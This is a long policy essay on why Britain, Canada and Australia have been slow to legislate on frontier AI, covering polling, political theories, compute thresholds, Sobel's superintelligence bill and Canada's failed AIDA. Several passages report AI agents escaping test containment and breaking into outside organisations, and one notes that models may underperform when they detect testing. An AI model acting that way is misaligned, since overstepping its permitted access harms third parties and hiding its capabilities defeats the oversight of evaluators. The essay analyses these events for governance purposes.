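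The warnings about AI that autumn do not seem to have changed the ranking much. In November, inflation and immigration tied for first at 37%, with the economy at 31%, according to Fakti.bg's *Inflation equals immigration as the leading concern in the UK*. ONS asked 3,520 adults a similar question between 7 October and 1 November and let them choose as many issues as they liked. The cost of living came first at 90%, followed by the NHS at 79% and the economy at 71%. AI does not appear in the published results, but ONS gives people a list of issues, so it can miss concerns that are not on it.

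In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

In five studies in the US and China, reported in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, people considered preventing human extinction a priority for society. The median American put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5%, but people thought the chance would have to be around 30% before preventing it should be society's highest priority. Voters might reasonably put a hospital appointment next month ahead of preventing a disaster they think is unlikely.

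Donald Trump's tariffs and threats of annexation dominated Canada's 2025 general election campaign, and the cost of living dominated Australia's the same year. Neither government had much reason to think voters would punish it for lacking an AI law.

Governments pass many laws that few voters ask for, so low salience cannot by itself explain the lack of a binding law on advanced AI. Hardly anybody names underground pipes as a national problem, yet Parliament legislated for a map of them in the same data bill that caused the copyright dispute. A department wanted the map, and ministers made time for it. Ministers can act on a low-salience issue, but delaying does them little political harm.

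### Theories of the gap between concern and law

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. If a law makes everyone slightly safer, each person benefits whether or not they campaigned for it, so most people leave the campaigning to others. A company that would lose millions under the law has a strong reason to hire lobbyists. Applied to AI, Olson's theory predicts that a few developers will be well organised, while a large public that sympathises with regulation will do very little to support it.

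James Q. Wilson developed this idea in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by asking who pays for a policy and who benefits. A law on frontier models would put most of its direct costs on a handful of developers and spread its benefits across the whole population. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics, because such laws usually need a skilled campaigner who can use a scandal or crisis to mobilise the public. His theory is more optimistic than Olson's because it predicts that long periods without a law will occasionally end when somebody exploits a disaster well.

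Anthony Downs's 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology* describes a cycle in which people suddenly discover a problem and demand a solution, then realise how much it would cost and gradually lose interest. Environmental concern in Britain fits this cycle fairly well. During the COP26 climate summit in November 2021, 40% of people named the environment as a major issue, the highest figure since Ipsos began asking in 1988 (Jersey Evening Post, *Environment moves to top of concerns for Britons amid Cop26 climate talks*, 2021). By July 2026, the environment was not among the top answers. Downs's theory predicts that public alarm about AI will rise after each serious incident and then fade, which would allow a government to wait it out.

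Downs added that organisations created while attention is high often survive after it falls. Sunak, for example, founded AISI at the height of the alarm in 2023, and it kept growing while ministers postponed the AI bill.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why some crises lead to laws and others do not. He described three largely separate streams: problems that get politicians' attention, proposals that specialists have already worked out, and political conditions such as a new government or a change in the national mood. A law becomes likely when the three come together in a "policy window", which usually closes quickly. His theory predicts that even a frightening AI incident will not lead to a law unless someone has a workable draft ready and ministers want to use it.

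### The letter and the refusal in autumn 2026

The weeks after Parliament returned in September 2026 were about as favourable for AI legislation as campaigners could have hoped. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, then resigned and said the race towards self-improving AI was "gambling with our lives". On 9 September his former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on keeping AI under control, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing public concern the same week.

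On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support of Sobel's superintelligence bill. They asked him to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement and to build "a coalition of the willing". Stan reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. They made up only about one in twenty members of the two Houses.

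The government refused, and gave fuller reasons the same day when it rejected the related proposal for a kill switch. A spokesperson said that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere. The government also said that companies were responsible for making their products safe, and pointed to AISI and the cyber bill (LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026)).

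At Labour's party conference a few weeks later, Narayan gave different reasons. He said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Breese reports that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer at CMS told her that the minister was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without a licence, but this is not a ban, and a developer with enough money can buy licences. The infrastructure argument is also temporary, because the government is trying to attract more data centres.

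None of these reasons concerns public opinion, and ministers would be unlikely to say openly that voters don't care enough. But LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an article sympathetic to the government, had already blamed "competing priorities" for the delay to the promised bill. Burnham's priorities on taking office, such as the cost of living, were near the top of the public's list. He later admitted he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*.

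Olson and Wilson would both have expected the refusal, but their theories do not closely fit what happened. ControlAI had largely solved the problem of organising. It had wealthy backers, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, wrote the bill and published the letter. The companies were not united in public opposition either. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him (LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*). Companies may still have resisted in private, since a developer can welcome slower progress in general and lobby against a particular clause.

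Downs's theory only partly fits these events. Public worry rose, as he would expect, but AI did not reach the top of the Ipsos index as the environment had in 2021, and attention had not clearly faded by early December. Burnham was more alarmed on 30 November than in September. By then, the Department for Work and Pensions had been attacked, and the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in one month than in the previous six months combined. The attacks and AISI's advice seem to have influenced him more than voters did.

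Kingdon's theory fits best. In September there was an obvious problem, but the new government was interested in other things and had just broken up its technology department. The only finished proposal was Sobel's ban, which went much further than anything ministers had considered, and the narrow testing bill that Labour had promised had no published text. When ministers acted in October, they used the cyber bill, which was already before Parliament. One weakness of the theory is that anyone can explain a missing law afterwards by saying that the problem, the proposal and the political will did not coincide. A better test would be whether ministers move quickly after the next serious incident if a draft bill is ready by then.

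### Why ministers acted on abuse images and chatbots

The same Parliament was much quicker to deal with other harms from AI. In February 2025 ministers introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which would make it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI tool designed to produce child sexual abuse images. That November they proposed letting approved organisations test whether ordinary models could produce such images, because a tester who produced one might otherwise have committed a crime. This would allow testing before anyone misused a model, which is close to what campaigners want for frontier AI.

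Ministers also acted on concern about chatbots. In December 2025, when more than 100 parliamentarians asked for stricter rules on superintelligent AI, the technology department replied that AI was already regulated. But the same week Liz Kendall said she was "especially worried" about teenagers using chatbots and ordered a review of gaps in the Online Safety Act (City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*). By late February ministers were seeking a power in the Crime and Policing Bill to close those gaps.

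One possible reason is that these harms have identifiable victims whose families can meet ministers, while a future catastrophe does not. Psychologists have found that people give more to help one named person than to help many strangers, and ministers may react the same way. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that parents' testimony was one reason for acting quickly, and that he and Kendall had met several bereaved families. He added that these families' losses concerned online experiences in general, not chatbots.

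Existing law may be another reason ministers acted on abuse images and chatbots rather than frontier models. AI-made abuse images were already illegal, because the Protection of Children Act 1978 has covered realistic fake photographs since 1994. The Online Safety Act already had a regulator, penalties and a list of duties, so bringing more chatbots under it required only a short amendment. Ministers who wanted to regulate frontier models would have had to decide what to measure, who would enforce the rules and which companies to cover.

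The parties also agreed that abuse images should be illegal, and companies have little to gain by opposing such a law. Members of several parties signed the letter about superintelligence, but no party's leadership supported it.

Comparing these cases with others from the same period helps to separate the three explanations.

| Proposal | Identifiable victims | Act or bill ready to amend | Agreement among parties | What ministers did |
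|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence for AI tools that make child abuse images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Put it in a bill |
| Online safety duties for more chatbots | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Sought a power |
| Disclosure of copyrighted training data | Yes | Yes | No | Rejected it four times |
| Powers over AI agents that escape control | Mostly organisations | Yes | Partly | Added a clause to the cyber bill |
| Testing frontier models before release | No | No | Partly | Promised a bill but published no text |

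Identifiable victims seem neither necessary nor sufficient for ministers to act on AI. The copyright dispute had famous victims, but ministers still rejected the disclosure rule. They proposed new powers over AI agents after attacks that mostly affected organisations rather than individuals.

Having an existing Act or a bill already in Parliament to amend appears to matter more, since ministers acted quickly only when they had one. But the government still rejected the copyright amendments to the data bill and the kill switch proposed for the cyber bill.

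Agreement among the parties matches the outcomes in the table well, but this is partly circular, because a proposal that ministers oppose lacks that agreement and, in Britain, does not become law. A more useful difference may be how much ministers had to settle before they could agree. There is little dispute about what a child abuse image is, and few people want a compromise on it. For frontier AI, even people who want a law disagree about which models it should cover.

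## Deciding which AI systems a law covers, and Canada's failed act

Anyone who drafts a law on frontier AI has to describe the systems it will cover before knowing what those systems can do. A description that is too narrow can leave out a dangerous model, while one that is too broad can require a firm that makes translation software to complete paperwork meant for companies like OpenAI. Canada's government introduced its AI act in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, and the original text had nothing specific on general-purpose models.

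People disagree about basic vocabulary. One submission to MPs on the British cyber bill, published by UK Parliament, preferred "autonomous or adaptive ML [machine learning] systems" to "artificial intelligence", because the usual term covers many systems that pose no new threat. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to the same bill to find out whether its phrase "relevant digital service" included AI models and agents, according to UK Parliament's list of amendments. The Tony Blair Institute called frontier AI "a poorly defined term" in its 2024 paper on the planned British bill, and used it only because the government and developers did.

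A legal trigger is the fact that brings a system under a law, such as the size of the model or of the company that made it. How accurate the trigger needs to be depends on what the law requires. Telling a regulator about a planned training run takes a developer very little time, so a trigger that includes too many models does little harm, but a ban backed by prison sentences needs a much more accurate trigger.

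### Counting the calculations used in training

A compute threshold is a trigger set by the number of calculations that a developer's computers perform while training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. For the kind of model behind most chatbots, a good estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more per parameter to work out how to correct the model.

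Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act would cover this model, but the 10^26 threshold in some American state laws would not. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, the developer would need to train on about 167 trillion tokens.

The great advantage of this trigger is that a developer can calculate whether a model will meet it before training starts. A regulator can also check the calculation roughly from the number of chips and how long they ran. Few people could cross the threshold by accident, because the training run above would cost about $17 million if each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent.

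A developer could easily stay just below the threshold. If it stopped training the first model at 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model would probably be almost as capable. Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that used 50 billion at a time would need 6 × 10^24 FLOP for the same 20 trillion tokens, half as much as the first model, although it is ten times larger.

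### Why the threshold gets weaker

Distillation means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of such answers would take 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about a two-hundredth of the 10^25 threshold. The small model might still gain much of the larger model's skill in a narrow field such as hacking. A law could add the compute used to train the larger model to the total, but a company that distils someone else's model may not know that figure.

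In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published enough detail about its V3 model for anyone to estimate the computation used to train it. V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A few weeks later DeepSeek released R1, a further-trained version of V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's best public model on several tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek then used about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1, to improve much smaller models. A law that covered only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would not have applied to any of these DeepSeek models.

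R1 also illustrates the problem of later training. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on a model and then another 3 × 10^24 on teaching it to solve hard problems. The model crosses the 10^25 threshold only if the law adds the two stages together. Adding them is the obvious answer, but it gets awkward when one company publishes a model and another improves it, because the second company may have added the dangerous skill while doing very little of the total training.

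The formula does not count computation at run time. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so the 100-billion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. If its user lets it work through 10 million tokens on one difficult problem, it uses 10,000 times as much, but its training figure stays the same. Since late 2024, developers have shown that models often do much better with more time to reason. A customer with a large budget could therefore get a model below the threshold to produce results that its developer never saw in testing.

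A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the 1.2 × 10^25 model two years later with only 1.5 × 10^24. Meanwhile, cheaper chips allow a growing number of ordinary models to exceed the threshold. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, so exceeding that figure was no longer exceptional.

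Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concludes that compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept most of these weaknesses but still recommend the threshold as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Their position is more convincing because no other measure is available so early, and mistakes that would be unacceptable in a ban are tolerable in a filter.

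### Measured capability and company size

A law could instead cover any model that can do something dangerous, such as take over a company's network without help. This is closer to what people worry about, and it would catch a small distilled model that a compute threshold missed. It would also catch specialised biology models, which need far less computation than a chatbot. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, tried to cover those with a separate compute threshold a thousand times lower.

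A law that covers AI systems based on what they can do is hard to apply because capabilities are hard to measure. In AISI's test in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated network in three out of ten attempts, and a statute would have to specify whether that counts as being able to do it. A different team with better tools might have got it to succeed in seven. A model may also do worse in a test than in real use, because the testers ran out of time or because it detected that it was being tested. Every developer near the threshold would have to pay for testing to find out whether the law applied.

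A more serious objection is that a duty to contain a model comes too late to make testing safe if it begins only once tests have shown that the model is dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, before anybody had the results. Some other trigger would have to cover the testing period.

Company size is the easiest criterion to check because companies already keep accounts. The British cyber bill uses it, although Narayan told MPs in February 2026 that size was "not a complete or perfect proxy" for risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026). The bill therefore has a separate way to cover small suppliers that essential services rely on. For frontier AI, the Tony Blair Institute wanted to start with well-resourced developers and exempt the rest, since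 large companies are best able to handle the paperwork.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make a more ambitious case for this kind of trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argue that the law should focus on the company, such as one that spends a very large amount on AI research, because many risks come from how a developer works rather than from the properties of one model. This approach would deal well with poor containment or weak security, which affect all of a developer's models, but it would do little about a small firm that downloads a powerful open-weight model and removes its safeguards.

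| Trigger | When a developer knows the law applies | Dangerous systems it can miss | Harmless systems it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Distilled models and specialised biology models | Large models with no dangerous skills |
| Measured capability | After testing | Models that do worse in tests than in use | Security tools made for defence |
| Developer size | At any time | Models from small laboratories | Low-risk products of large companies |
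| Outcome | Possibly not until harm occurs | Systems whose danger nobody can prove in advance | Depends on how widely courts read the definition |

A law can combine triggers. It might require developers to notify a regulator of any training run above a compute threshold and keep the model contained during testing, then impose further duties only if the tests found dangerous skills. This would use each measure for what it does best, but the statute would be longer and MPs would have more to debate.

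### The outcome test in Sobel's bill

Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence defines the systems it covers by the harm they could do. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, as published by the campaign group ControlAI, defines a system as superintelligent if it could seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Mondaq (2026) gives essentially the same definition for the version Sobel introduced in September.

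This definition won't go out of date when engineers invent a cheaper way to train models, and it names the danger that most concerns the bill's supporters. It also avoids arguments about whether a machine is really intelligent. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026) records that Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, preferred a definition from a Google DeepMind paper that ranks AI on five levels of ability, starting from an unskilled human. Such a scale is useful for describing progress, but it doesn't measure danger, since a system could outperform every human at chess, law and medicine without being a threat to the police.

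If detectives suspected a London laboratory of developing a superintelligent system and nothing had yet gone wrong, a prosecutor would have to prove what the system could do. Courts often deal with unused capabilities. An expert can tell a jury that a gun works without anyone having fired it at a person, but no expert has a test for whether an AI system could neutralise the British Army. AISI could not even say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. "Neutralise" is also a much more demanding standard than "circumvent". An agent that can break into a police database arguably circumvents the police, and the court would have to decide whether the possible damage was serious enough.

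ControlAI's bill avoids some of this difficulty by also making it a crime to take reckless risks. The prosecutor would not need to show that the laboratory had built a superintelligent system or come close to building one. The court would presume a substantial risk if the work had produced a "material improvement" in any of four "precursor" skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology. An improvement is material if a qualified expert would consider it meaningful. The prosecutor would then have to show that a reasonable developer would not have gone ahead. Proof that the laboratory broke safety rules set by ministers would normally be enough.

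In practice, the outcome definition therefore becomes a capability trigger that is easily met. Almost every new frontier model is better at hacking than the last, so the presumption of risk would apply to nearly any laboratory that builds one in Britain. The bill is stricter about activities designed to produce a material improvement in hacking. These count as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. On a literal reading, a British security firm that trained an agent to break into its clients' systems at their request could be committing a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

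The bill would also make automated AI research a crime. It covers AI systems that do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy", meaning that no person has approved their goals and methods before each important stage. A developer could stay within the law by having staff approve every stage. A court could at least check this from the company's records, unlike whether a system could defeat an army.

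Supporters could fairly reply that the bill is meant to stop developers early, so a court should not have to wait for a catastrophe. But then the precursor skills would determine which systems the law covers, and Parliament would be voting for much wider restrictions than the headline definition suggests.

Sobel's separate proposal for a kill switch would let a minister act in an emergency only with reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had already helped to compromise an important network (UK Parliament, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, 2026). A judge could review that decision fairly easily, because there would be an incident to examine. Under the superintelligence bill, by contrast, a minister who reasonably believed that a precursor skill was approaching a dangerous level could order a company to stop work for up to six months. The minister could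 renew the order, and the company need not have broken any law.

An outcome definition suits an emergency order better than a criminal offence. A minister can act on AISI's assessment of a likely danger and withdraw the order if the assessment changes, but a jury must be sure before it convicts.

### Short Acts with the details left for later

Legislators usually deal with the drafting problem by passing a framework Act, which states the law's purpose and creates powers but leaves the details to ministers or a regulator. Critics call extreme examples skeleton bills. The Tony Blair Institute recommended a version of this for Britain, with thresholds, safety requirements, rules on access to models, test methods and reporting formats largely left out of the Act. It also warned ministers against copying the companies' voluntary promises straight into statute. Ho and colleagues estimate that a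 compute threshold could be badly out of date within two years. Passing a new Act can easily take that long.

Critics object that MPs would approve a power without knowing what ministers will do with it, and would have little say afterwards. Under the negative procedure, a minister's regulations stay in force unless either House votes against them, usually within 40 days. Under the affirmative procedure, Parliament must approve them, but MPs almost always do. The Commons last rejected such regulations in 1979, according to the Hansard Society. A House of Lords committee argued in *Democracy Denied?* (2021) that governments use skeleton bills too often and that these bills shift power from Parliament to ministers.

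Sobel's bill could send people to prison, yet it leaves a lot to ministers. They would decide what precautions developers must take and even the size of the fines for ignoring them. The negative procedure would apply to both, although Parliament would have to approve any addition to the list of precursor skills. The bill's one good safeguard is that, before making rules on precautions, the minister must give Parliament a statement of the dangers they address, how each precaution would help, and why the rules are no stricter than necessary. The timetable is less careful, because the Act would take effect three months after Royal Assent but ministers would have six months to set up protection for people who report their own mistakes.

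The government's new clause on AI in the cyber bill raises the same objection. Ministers tabled it on 19 October, and further regulations and an industry consultation will follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith complained that this was the last real stage for amendments, which left Parliament probably a single day to examine powers over AI companies worldwide. Miller reports that when Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. Miller also sees a gap in the clause's trigger, "loss of oversight or control", because a business that never supervised its AI agents has no oversight to lose.

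Parliament has a good reason to delegate powers when it can't know every future case, but if ministers can't give one example, it is a sign that they have not thought enough about what they are asking for. According to UK Parliament, Clement-Jones's challenge to the bill's power over the code of practice follows a recommendation from the Lords committee that examines delegated powers.

Parliament can keep more control without writing technical numbers into an Act. It could require ministers to publish draft regulations before the final vote, list the factors they must consider when changing a threshold, or make the powers expire after three years unless both Houses renew them. These steps take time, but they would address much of the democratic objection. They would be less helpful to developers who want to know a year ahead what the law will require of them.

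### A regulator that works from principles

Parliament could also give the job to an expert regulator and tell it what to achieve. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development. Existing bodies would handle most other uses of AI, with updated laws on copyright, discrimination and AI agents. Biological design tools would get separate defensive measures, which makes sense because many of them are too small to count as frontier AI.

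A principle states a goal, such as keeping a model contained during testing, while a rule specifies the means, such as disconnecting the test computers from the internet. Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues (2024) set out the argument for starting with principles in *From Principles to Rules*. Safety methods for frontier AI are immature, and developers know more about them than officials do, so a detailed rule written now would probably be wrong. Under a principle, the developer has to find a method that works and convince the regulator. Schuett and colleagues expect regulation to become more rule-based as regulators learn.

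According to Mondaq, Anthropic discovered in the summer of 2026 that some of its models had reached the internet during tests and compromised three organisations, because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner. A rule requiring laboratories to check the connection before every test might well have prevented this. But a laboratory could follow such a rule perfectly and still lose control of agents that found an unforeseen way out. A duty to keep agents contained would cover both cases.

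Principles give companies less certainty, which matters most to small firms without large legal departments. They are also harder to enforce, because the regulator has to understand each developer's methods well enough to judge them. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority, relied on principles before the 2008 crisis and supervised the banks too lightly. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, said in 2009 that the approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

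Workplace safety is a more encouraging precedent. Since 1974, British employers have had a general duty to protect their staff as far as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors regularly prosecute companies that fail to do so. Courts can apply this duty partly because codes and decades of cases show what reasonable practice looks like, but a frontier AI regulator would have neither at first.

The organisations behind the Tony Blair Institute's paper disagreed about when to create a regulator. Some wanted one soon, while others preferred to wait for better standards and perhaps give ministers interim powers. The paper firmly opposed making AISI the regulator, because AISI would lose the trust of developers. Ritchie and colleagues also acknowledged that Britain lacks the EU's ability to shape markets, so a regulator in London would have limited leverage over companies in California.

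Smith worries that wide discretion would discourage those companies from releasing their models in Britain. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Ritchie and his co-authors worked. The research found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. The gap is fairly small, considering that only the EU has a comprehensive AI law. Britain has no frontier AI law, so such a law can't explain the British figure.

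A principles-based regulator is probably the best available solution to the drafting problem, provided that Parliament decides what harm the regulator must prevent and whom it covers. The law would still need a trigger to identify "the most advanced AI development", and a compute threshold that the regulator can change would be adequate to start with. But legislators would also have to trust an organisation that does not exist yet, and Canada's act, which required even more trust from legislators, failed to win it.

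### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. The bill contained three proposed acts. One would have replaced the country's private-sector privacy law, another would have created a tribunal to hear privacy cases, and the third was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, usually called AIDA.

AIDA would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems. A company responsible for one would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased results, monitor the system, publish a plain description of it and tell the minister if it was likely to cause serious harm. The minister could have ordered an audit or made a company stop using a dangerous system. Companies that broke these rules could have faced fines of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. For the worst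 offences, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm, the maximum fine would have been C$25 million or 5%, and individuals could have gone to prison.

The bill left the definition of a high-impact system to regulations that the government would write after Parliament passed the act. A company could therefore learn from the bill how large its fine might be, but not whether the law applied to it. The bill defined harm as physical, psychological or economic harm to individuals and damage to property, so it was also unclear how the act would deal with harm to society as a whole. The official in charge of enforcement would have worked for the same ministry that promoted the AI industry.

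In March 2023 the government published a companion document to explain its plans. It mentioned systems that screen job applicants, identify people from their faces or bodies, influence behaviour on a large scale, or are critical to health and safety. It also said that writing the regulations would take about two years, so the act would not take effect before 2025. The document was not binding, so a later minister could have chosen a different list of systems.

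MPs approved the bill in principle in April 2023, ten months after its introduction. The Speaker had allowed separate votes on AIDA and the privacy parts, and both passed. The bill then went to the Commons industry committee, where Champagne announced in September that he would amend it but did not provide the wording. Committee members objected that they could not question witnesses properly about amendments nobody had seen, and the government produced the full text only at the end of November.

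The amendments improved AIDA a good deal. They named seven classes of high-impact system:

- decisions about employment
- decisions about who gets a service, and on what terms
- the use of biometric data
- moderating and recommending online content
- healthcare and emergency services
- decisions by courts and tribunals
- policing

They also added duties for developers of general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, gave more powers to the new AI commissioner and clarified which company in a supply chain was responsible for what. But they arrived 17 months after the bill, when the committee had already been hearing witnesses for two months. Witnesses who had prepared evidence on the original text now had to consider a substantially different bill.

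### Opposition from several sides

Civil society groups thought AIDA was too weak and complained that the government had written it without consulting the public. In 2024, dozens of organisations and experts, including trade unions, asked ministers to take it out of Bill C-27 and start again. They objected to its narrow definition of harm and to the regulator's lack of independence. First Nations leaders said the government had not consulted them either.

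Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had different complaints. Their representatives told the committee in early 2024 that parts of the bill were still too broad or inconsistent with other countries' rules. Google and Meta particularly objected to the bill covering systems that recommend content. Jim Balsillie, who used to run BlackBerry and often criticises large technology companies, also wanted the government to scrap the act and start again.

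AIDA's supporters included Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, who signed an open letter with more than 70 others in April 2023 urging MPs to pass it quickly. The signatories thought an imperfect framework that ministers could improve later was better than years of delay. This was a reasonable argument for delegation, but many of the bill's critics did not trust the government with the details.

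The committee began voting on the bill clause by clause in the spring of 2024. It started with the privacy parts, stalled there, especially over the proposed tribunal, and never voted on AIDA's clauses. In September the New Democratic Party ended its agreement to keep Justin Trudeau's minority government in office. A dispute over government documents then blocked most business in the House of Commons for most of the autumn. On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament on his advice. Bill C-27 died that day, more than two and a half years after Champagne had introduced it.

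### Canadian policy since 2025

Mark Carney replaced Trudeau, won the election in April 2025 and appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. In June, Solomon said Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation, and that he would concentrate on the economic benefits of AI. He did not plan to reintroduce AIDA unchanged.

Ministers have since spent heavily on the industry. Their June 2026 strategy came with an initial C$2.7 billion, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). The budget of 5 November added plans to give Canadian companies access to 500 megawatts of computing capacity. It also mentioned an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in the developer Cohere and a C$150 million contribution to LawZero, a safety research organisation in Montreal. The government is therefore still supporting AI safety, but by funding research instead of imposing duties.

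New legislation deals mostly with everyday harms. On 10 June, ministers introduced Bill C-34, an online safety bill that covers chatbots (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). Its scope is easier to understand than AIDA's, since most people know what a chatbot is, but a duty to act "responsibly" again leaves much to be decided later. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs a Canadian AI safety campaign group, told the Canadian Press that the bill's effectiveness depended on how the details were worked out. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wanted it to go further on chatbots that flatter their users.

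In September 2026 Solomon promised a technology super-regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*). A week later he said that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). By 3 December he was saying that a global board was urgently needed, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Global News reports that he did not directly say whether anyone had agreed to set it up.

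He spoke days after the government disclosed an apparent AI-enabled attack on its own systems, which affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. His response included C$2 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to research cyber defence. None of these measures gives a Canadian regulator the power to examine a frontier model or stop its release.

### Vagueness, bundling and the calendar

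Vagueness did a lot to turn people against AIDA. Because the bill did not define its main term, civil society groups could reasonably fear that ministers would exempt too many systems, and companies could reasonably fear that they would include too many. A clear definition would still have drawn opposition, as Google's and Meta's objections to the seven classes show, but the government could have negotiated specific wording with its opponents. Because it published its definition so late, it had to deal with complaints about vagueness before it could debate the content.

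But bundling AIDA with privacy reform was a bigger problem than vagueness, because the committee got stuck on the privacy clauses, which were much more detailed. The privacy reform had its own opponents, and an earlier version had already died when Trudeau called the 2021 election. Because the committee took the bill in order, AIDA had to wait on a dispute about a privacy tribunal, much as Britain's safety measures later had to wait for a settlement on copyright. The Speaker's decision to allow separate votes suggests that the government could have separated the acts without much difficulty.

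A separate AI bill would probably have reached clause-by-clause votes, but it might still have lost them because the government had no majority on the committee and most witnesses wanted major changes or a fresh start. Bundling is therefore a better explanation for why MPs never decided on AIDA than for the lack of agreement about it.

AIDA failed immediately because the parliamentary session ended before it passed, but lack of time is a weak explanation. The session lasted more than three years, and the bill was before MPs for most of it. The government took ten months to reach the first important vote and another seven to publish its amendments. If it had introduced a finished text in 2022, the bill might have become law well before Trudeau's minority government collapsed.

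It is also hard to blame the calendar for what happened after prorogation killed AIDA, the privacy reform and an online harms bill on the same day. By June 2026 Carney's ministers had introduced separate new bills on privacy and online safety, but no replacement for AIDA. The government in office until January 2025 was trying to pass an AI law, though it handled the effort badly, while the government since then has preferred to legislate on other things.

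## Whether existing law must be shown to fail first, and Australia's change of course

Australia's government never introduced an AI bill, unlike Canada's, which lost one in parliament. It proposed binding rules in September 2024 and dropped them in December 2025, saying that existing law could do most of what was needed. It promised a different set of binding rules in November 2026, after an AI agent got into a government health website. Much of the argument over these changes was about how much has to go wrong before a new law is justified.

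### The burden of proof

"Existing law first" is the view that a government should make new rules for AI only when someone has identified a harm that current law cannot deal with, even after small changes. This puts the burden of proof on those who want new rules. Ministers often combine it with the separate claim that sector regulators are the best people to oversee AI, but someone can hold either view without the other. A person could want the medicines regulator to oversee medical AI and also think it needs new powers today. Someone else could favour a single AI regulator in principle and still want evidence that the existing ones had failed.

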